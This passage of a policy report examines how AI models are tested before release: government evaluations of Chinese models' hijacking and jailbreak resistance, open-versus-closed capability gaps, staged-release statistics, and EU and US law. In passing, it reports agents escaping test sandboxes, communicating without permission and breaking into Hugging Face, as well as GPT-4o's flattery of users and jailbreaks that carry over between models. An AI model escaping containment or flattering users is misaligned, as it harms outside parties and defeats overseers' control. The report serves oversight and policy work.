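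GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models in several ways. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, although CAISI's automated attacker eventually succeeded, in fewer attempts than it needed against the American hosted models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building a working exploit. A company that tested only the questions would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

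In these safeguard tests, CAISI left the hosted American models' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only its built-in refusals. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between a hosted service and a download, but less fair as a measure of how well the developers trained their models. Z.AI had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so a company that adopted the model in its first three weeks had no results in these areas from either Z.AI or CAISI.

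Developers' own tests can also overstate a model's general abilities. DeepSeek's tests of its V4 Pro model put it roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and kept some private. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro may have learned from public test questions, or DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which the model did best. The private test may also require skills that V4 Pro lacks.

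The timing was better for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, when Moonshot could still have kept the weights private.

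The testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations whose systems an attacker has already entered. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot could have used the assessment to decide whether to delay the release, but it had announced the date before the results existed, and the testers had no power to change it.

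Outside tests matter more when developers publish little. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Companies that build on these models have to rely on government testers, volunteers or their own testing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Hosted models usually gain dangerous abilities before open-weight models do. If an open-weight model catches up six months later, defenders have about that long to prepare before people can use those abilities without a provider's monitoring and filters. The longer the gap, the more testing hosted models can help protect people from open ones.

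In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best hosted models by four to seven months in carrying out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from beginner exercises to expert problems. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier.

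The estimate depends on two recent open-weight models, and the institute did not try hard to get the best performance from them, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. When the estimate was made, no open-weight model had yet matched the large jump in cyber ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If open developers take longer to match it, the gap will widen again.

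Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models are falling further behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November 2026 that they might fall as much as nine months behind because of stricter American controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation (copying abilities from a competitor's model). It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla and a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, both discussed below. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, however, reports that a new Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material from its training data. One benchmark is weaker evidence than a broad set of tests, but a model's narrow strength in hacking may matter more to defenders than its general lag.

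Estimates of the gap in general ability also vary. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months, using data from other organisations.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, trends report | General ability | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
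| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's full set, but only five months behind on the British institute's short cyber tasks. A gap in months can also be misleading, because the same gap represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

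The British institute estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. V4 Pro made less progress on average, but its lower price narrows the practical difference, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### Why a correction does not spread by itself

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT's users did not have to do anything. DeepSeek could publish R1-0528 but could not install it on anyone else's computer. A company still using the January weights would have to learn about the update, download it, repeat any fine-tuning, test the result and replace the old model. Someone who had built a derivative model would have to rebuild it from the new weights, and its users would then have to switch to the new version.

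Updating the model may not fix the problem. The updated R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test. The research organisation FAR.AI found a similar failure in later DeepSeek models. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on V4 Pro. A company that promptly updated from V3.2 to V4 Pro would still have had a publicly known weakness.

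DeepSeek also has no list of the people it would need to warn. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but a download count does not identify the products that contain a model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy were already using Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee's report is political and argues for American alternatives, but on this point it agrees with Tse and colleagues, one of whose organisations is a Chinese developer of open models.

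Because many products share a few base models, one flaw can make them all fail in the same way. Tse and colleagues also note that people who upload derivatives of a model often drop the restrictions on its use, and they could easily drop a safety warning too. Companies that host open-weight models for many customers are best placed to spread a correction, since each can replace the model for everyone it serves, but they cannot reach people who run private copies.

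The British institute points out that open weights also give users a dependable base that a provider cannot change or withdraw. A company running its own copy of a model would not have received a change like the GPT-4o update overnight. It can test a new version for as long as it likes before deciding whether to adopt it.

### The redis-py fault

ChatGPT's data leak of March 2023 began in a part of the service separate from the language model, as OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains.

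1. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that they did not have to consult the main database for every request.
2. The servers reached Redis through a shared set of connections, which redis-py managed. A server sent a request, collected the reply and then freed the connection for another request.
3. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection.
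4. The next request on that connection, perhaps for a different user, collected the leftover reply.
5. Usually the reply contained the wrong type of data and caused an error. Sometimes the type happened to match, and the server accepted another person's information as the right answer.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI accidentally caused far more request cancellations by changing its servers. Some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. This included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

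OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their details seen by someone else. To see them, another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, wrote a patch and sent it to the maintainers of Redis, who released a fix. It also searched its logs to identify and notify the people affected, and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it.

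A conventional test could easily have missed this fault. With only one test user, any leftover reply would have contained that user's own data, so nothing would have looked wrong. A test with many simulated users might have missed it too if few requests were cancelled. Finding it in advance would have required testing a copy of the whole service, including the server change that triggered the fault, under heavy use.

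### Libraries, weights and closed components

OpenAI traced the redis-py fault to one version of the library's client, used with one type of Redis system. Nobody can locate R1's weakness to jailbreaks that precisely, so correcting it in the weights means retraining the model. Retraining may also change unrelated behaviour, so the new version needs wider testing than a small software patch does.

| | Open-source library | Open weights | Hosted closed model |
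|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look for the cause of a fault? | Anyone who can read the code | Anyone can experiment, but the cause is hard to trace | Mainly the provider |
| What does a correction involve? | Changing particular lines | Retraining, or adding filters around the model | Whatever the provider chooses |
| Who has to install it? | Each product's maker | Each holder of a copy | The provider, once for everyone |
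| Can a bad update reach everyone at once? | Only products that install it automatically | No | Yes |

Code that anyone can read helps only if someone reads it and the correction reaches users. For the flaw in the Brotli library, that took months. People also need to know which programs have flaws. Colville reports that Z.AI took down a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in other people's software, and now says it will publish future findings through Chinese state databases.

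Some packages are malicious from the start, like the one on PyPI in Anthropic's 2026 incident. A chatbot's maker can reduce this risk by keeping each library at a chosen version and checking any new release before installing it. These precautions also delay legitimate fixes, so the maker needs a quick way to approve urgent ones.

Closed components also fail. OpenAI's own server change triggered the redis-py fault, and outsiders could not have inspected that change. The faulty GPT-4o update also changed a closed model on closed servers. A company that builds on a hosted model gets the provider's corrections automatically, but it also gets the provider's mistakes and usually cannot examine their cause. It can still add checks to the parts of the product it controls. The check OpenAI added in 2023 would catch another user's data in a Redis reply whether the next fault was in the open library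 or in OpenAI's own code.

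## What the cases share and what a laboratory stage would require

Developers ran tests before all the main releases described so far, but none went through a complete laboratory stage. The table answers the six questions about such a stage for nine cases. "Unknown" means there is too little public information to tell.

| Case | Were failures contained? | Was the tested version the released one? | Were conditions realistic? | Could a preset result stop the release? | Could outsiders check? | Could the release be undone? |
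|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, 2023 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only the open library | The service, but not the leak |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Unknown | Yes, but not for derivatives | Unknown | Unknown | After release | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Until the A/B test | Yes, as far as is known | Only in the A/B test | No | No | Yes, within days |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Yes | Nearly | Partly | Unknown (secret thresholds) | Partly before release, fully after | No |
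| GPT-5.4 simulation, 2026 | Yes | Same weights, different software | Mostly | No | Partly, with public data | Yes |
| OpenAI's cyber test, July 2026 | No | Mainly a model not meant for release | Partly | Not a release decision | Partly | Not for Hugging Face |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Yes, as far as is known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chosen partners before, anyone after | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes, as far as is known | Nearly | Partly | It led to safeguards and limits | Partly | Yes |
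| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No public exposure | Never released | Unknown | Release stopped, threshold unpublished | No | Nothing to undo |

Hosted chatbots do best on the last question, as the GPT-4o rollback showed, and worst on results set in advance and outside checks. Seven of the nine cases involved a decision about releasing a model, and an outsider could not have said beforehand in any of those seven which score would stop the release.

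Containment depends more on what a model can do than on whether its weights are public. The worst failure of containment, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved hosted models with tools. A text-only model is easy to contain whether it is hosted or its weights are public.

Open weights make a release irreversible and leave derivatives untested. They also let outsiders check the model more thoroughly, though usually too late to influence the release. A company that builds a chatbot on open weights can withdraw the chatbot but not the underlying model.

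### Requirements for a hosted chatbot

A test is good evidence about a product only while the product stays the same. Before the final tests, a company should freeze the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and the software that runs them. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, mainly because OpenAI tested the right weights in a setup that didn't match deployment. The company can still make changes, but after each one it should repeat the tests that the change could affect. After a server change like the one that set off the 2023 data leak, those would include a test with many simultaneous users.

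The first tests must be contained. An agent must have no route to outside systems, monitors must be able to interrupt it, and staff must investigate any attempted escape before they resume testing. OpenAI had a warning in May 2026 that its agents were communicating without permission, but the people who restarted the tests in July did not know about it. Containment should be strongest when testers have switched off a model's safeguards.

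Later tests need realistic conditions. Replaying real conversations is a good start, but it did not detect GPT-5.4's increase in replies that encourage emotional reliance, and dependence may take weeks to develop. A company can learn how a chatbot affects people over time only by having people use it, so it cannot complete its testing without exposing someone to those effects.

Before any of these tests, the company should write down what would stop the release. A useful rule includes the measure, the amount of testing, the limit and the person who decides. It should also give weight to testers' judgement, since some expert testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong even though every score looked good. For example, the rule could be that if two of ten testers object, the launch is blocked until someone outside the product team has answered the objection in writing.

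A company may have good reasons not to publish its thresholds, especially for weapons, but it could share them with a regulator or auditor instead. METR needed the thresholds to judge OpenAI's gpt-oss study but did not get them.

Outside testers need access to the final version of the model and its chain of thought, and enough time to test it. Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of Astra, which was too short for patient red-teaming. Outside testers also need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval.

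The first members of the public to use a new version should be volunteers who know it is experimental. OpenAI gave users no such choice with the GPT-4o update. Mollen points out that people cannot easily avoid a system that their employer or a government office is trying out, so asking for consent is not always enough. Volunteers should be able to leave without losing access to the ordinary chatbot, and to have their data deleted.

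The company should then widen access in steps that are long enough to learn from. It gave the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days of starting the full release. Changes to servers and libraries should also be released in steps, because a fault like the one in redis-py would expose fewer people's data if the change first reached only a small share of users.

A company has to keep monitoring after release for harms that users do not report, such as the distress that OpenAI was not looking for in early 2025. Good records also help a company find the people it has harmed, as OpenAI's logs did after the 2023 leak.

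### Worst-case testing and staged access for open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so before release it has to do much of the work that a hosted provider can leave until afterwards. The most important substitute for recall is to test the worst case by retraining the model for malicious use and testing the result. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss showed that this is feasible.

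The result needs a safety margin because attackers will have better methods later, as GLM-5.3's rapid improvement at hacking suggests. If a developer's altered model falls just below the limit, the developer should expect someone else to exceed it.

The developer can replace gradual exposure with staged access, offering the model first as a hosted service, then giving the weights to vetted testers, and publishing them only after a separate decision. The testers need the weights so they can try to remove the safeguards. Z.AI and Moonshot announced publication dates before the testing was complete. A developer should instead set the date after seeing the results.

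Companies that build on the model must themselves meet the requirements for hosted chatbots. They also need a record of which models and libraries their products contain, and a way to receive warnings. Otherwise a developer that discovers a serious flaw has no way to reach them, and DeepSeek would have this problem today.

### An example with 10 million users

Suppose a company has a hosted chatbot with 10 million weekly users, who each have ten conversations a week. Before releasing a new version to everyone, it plans to run 100,000 simulated conversations, then give the version to 1,000 consenting users for four weeks, and then to 1% of users for two weeks.

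If a step produces no failures, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. The table applies it to failures per conversation and to harms per person. Some harms, such as dependence, develop across many conversations, so it is better to count them per person.

| Step | People | Conversations | Highest plausible rate per conversation | Highest plausible rate per person |
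|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tests | None | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | No information |
| Volunteers, four weeks | 1,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 1% of users, two weeks | 100,000 | 2 million | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Everyone, first week | 10 million | 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

The volunteers have fewer conversations than the closed tests contained, so this step is worse at finding rare bad answers. It is even less sensitive than the table suggests, because 40 conversations with one person are less varied than 40 with different people. The step is useful because the conversations continue naturally and volunteers can explain what bothers them. It would almost certainly reveal obvious flattery like that of the GPT-4o update.

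The company could also use these numbers to set a stopping rule. Suppose it will not release a version that fails seriously in 1 in 100,000 conversations or more. A version that fails at exactly that rate would get through the closed tests without a serious failure about 37% of the time, so a clean result there is only weak evidence that a version is below the limit. In the 2 million conversations of the 1% step, the same version would fail seriously about 20 times on average. If the company continues only when it finds 12 or fewer serious failures, it has less than a 4% chance of wrongly passing this version.

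Under this rule, the company would sometimes hold back a chatbot that was good enough. A version with half the permitted failure rate would still exceed 12 failures about 21% of the time. The company could reduce such mistakes by testing for longer.

Gradual exposure also limits the damage. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, users in the 1% step would experience about 20 serious failures in two weeks. If the company skipped this step, users would experience about 1,000 in the first week.

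Because many harms also occur without the chatbot, the company needs a comparison group of the same size that keeps the old version. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, about 70 of the 100,000 people in the 1% step would show possible signs of psychosis or mania even if the new version made no difference. An ordinary statistical test would have about a 75% chance of detecting an increase from 70 to 105, but less than a 10% chance of detecting an increase from 70 to 77.

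All these figures hold only if the company recognises every failure it is looking for. They also cover only six weeks of use by real people, so they cannot rule out a dependence that takes six months to develop.

### Lessons from drug trials

The steps in this example resemble the phases of drug development. Companies usually test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then give it to a few dozen people to check its safety and dose. Next, they test it in up to several hundred patients. Larger trials, often with a few thousand patients, then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. By the rule of three, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug can miss a side effect that occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000, which is one reason monitoring continues once the drug is on sale.

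An ethics committee reviews a drug trial, researchers usually register its main measures in advance, and many large trials have an independent committee that can recommend stopping them early. A regulator then decides whether the results are good enough for the company to sell the drug. OpenAI had much more data on the GPT-4o update than a drug company gets from a typical trial, but nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the launch.

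The EU's AI Act has a closer model in its rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess students. According to Mollen, a company testing outside an officially supervised programme has to write a plan that states the test's aims and duration, submit it to the authorities and register it in an EU database. The company must also get participants' informed consent, give vulnerable people extra protection and be able to delete the data of anyone who withdraws. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

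A general chatbot does not usually count as a high-risk system, so these conditions would not normally apply to an A/B test like OpenAI's. They would still suit the volunteer step in the example, but fit the 1% step less well because a company cannot easily explain an experiment to 100,000 people or find out which of them are vulnerable. One compromise would be to notify everyone in that step and let them switch back with one click.

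Both comparisons fail in important ways. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, and the trial measures whether the drug helps with those conditions. People use the same chatbot for homework, programming and comfort after a bereavement, so there is no single benefit to weigh against the risks. A chatbot could pass a trial on medical questions and still work badly as a companion. The best a company can do is test the most common and most dangerous uses separately and say which uses it did not test.

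A drug's active ingredient also stays the same after approval, while chatbots keep changing. If each of GPT-4o's five earlier updates had gone through the six weeks of public testing in the example, one after another, testing would have taken 30 weeks of the model's first year. A workable system therefore needs shorter tests for smaller changes. Deciding what counts as small is difficult, and OpenAI misjudged it with the April update.

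Consent in a drug trial mainly protects the person who takes the drug. An agent can harm people who never used it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and no volunteer can accept that risk for them. Volunteers can therefore consent to receiving odd or unhelpful answers, but a model with tools still needs containment.

### What the law demands in December 2026

The EU has the most extensive binding rules. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

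Open-source models are partly exempt. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It must still address copyright and summarise its training data, and models with systemic risk are not exempt. GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because its licence requires some large businesses to pass a security review. For smaller models, the exemption means developers can withhold information that would help the makers of derivatives, who are often the only people able to test the finished product.

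The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Restricting access would work well against a hosted chatbot but poorly against weights that people have already downloaded.

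So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which agents had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

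Virkkunen also said that the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The act itself requires evaluation and adversarial testing but is less explicit about who must do it. The detailed requirement for external evaluators is in the voluntary Code of Practice, so a developer that has not signed the Code might argue that its own tests are enough.

The escapes may lead to the first major dispute about how far the act covers testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. The act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a case could depend on whether an agent that breaks out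 of a sandbox is still in a laboratory. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already disagree about the act's reach.

In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July, requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (FOX 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*), but the audits become compulsory only a year later.

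Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is an improvement, but an annual compliance audit mainly checks whether a company followed the rules and its own procedures. The audit could happen months after a release, and a company could pass it with a weak set of tests.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and concentrates on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report before or at release and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), any of these developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use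 internally. The summaries matter because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Since October, New York has opened a registration portal for large developers and set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. A stricter version of the RAISE Act, proposed by legislators but not yet law, would require yearly audits and impose daily fines, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

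The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and does not seem to apply to the rest of the industry. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

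On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor could therefore start work before the standards exist.

None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Most focus on catastrophes such as large cyberattacks, so they would have done little about the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A separate New York law will protect minors from sycophantic and emotionally manipulative chatbots by restricting them from June 2027.

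Congress could still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from adding their own requirements for outside audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI.

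### Objections to mandatory testing

Opponents of AI regulation often cite its cost. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing. Compulsory testing would cost developers money, but poor testing already costs others money, as it did Hugging Face when it had to rebuild its machines.

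CCIA has a better argument about conflicting rules. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned in December that differences between states burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A common national test would solve that problem, provided it was at least as strict as the best state rules. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued for a federal law built that way.

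Delaying a release can make users less safe as well as cost money. GPT-5 handled users in distress better than GPT-4o did, so six more weeks of testing would have left people with the worse model for six more weeks. A fixed waiting period for every change would therefore be a mistake. Regulators could let companies make urgent corrections at once and test them fully afterwards, as long as the change is narrow and the company can reverse it. This exception would not suit open weights, because a company cannot recall a bad correction once it has released it.

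Testing rules may also protect large companies from competition, since they can more easily afford the staff and lawyers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to get rules that give them a "moat". Illinois and New York largely avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But this threshold also exempts a small company that removes the safeguards from an open model and offers the result to millions of people.

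It would be better to base the amount of testing required on how many people use a product and what it can do. A start-up with 5,000 users and a text-only chatbot might need only closed tests and a group of volunteers. It would need more testing as it grew, or if it gave the chatbot tools. Public testing centres such as New York's could lower the cost for small firms if the centres offered to test products as well as review large developers' plans.

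Some fear that foreign rivals will catch up while domestic companies wait. Megan Stokes of CCIA said that conflicting state laws would hurt start-ups and weaken American competitiveness, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*. Estimates from 2026 put leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, roughly three to eight months behind the best hosted ones. A six-week wait would use up between a sixth and half of that lead, a considerable loss.

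However, delaying every release by six weeks would shrink a company's lead by only six weeks in total if it kept working on the next model in the meantime. Competitors who train their models on the answers of released models would also have to wait longer. Foreign companies would not escape the rules entirely, because the EU and New York apply theirs to developers based elsewhere. That last point is much weaker for open weights, since a government cannot easily stop people from downloading a model published in another country.

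The hardest objection to answer is that compulsory tests may create false confidence. A company could tune its chatbot to the official test, pass it and advertise the result as proof of safety. Mollen warns that binding rules can encourage a checklist mentality, in which researchers do what the form requires and stop thinking about the harm. Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord, though her company sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter standards for them.

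Under two California laws from September, auditors will have to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they also may not audit a company if they have an interest that could impair their judgement, or review their own earlier work. Illinois requires companies to have an audit but California does not, so each state has part of a solution. Neither state stops a company from choosing the auditor it expects to be most lenient. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers.

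Companies could also report results that are harder to advertise than a pass mark but more useful. In the example, the company could say that serious failures probably occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, based on two weeks of use by 1% of its users, and that it does not know about effects that take longer to appear. Users and regulators would then know what the company has not tested.
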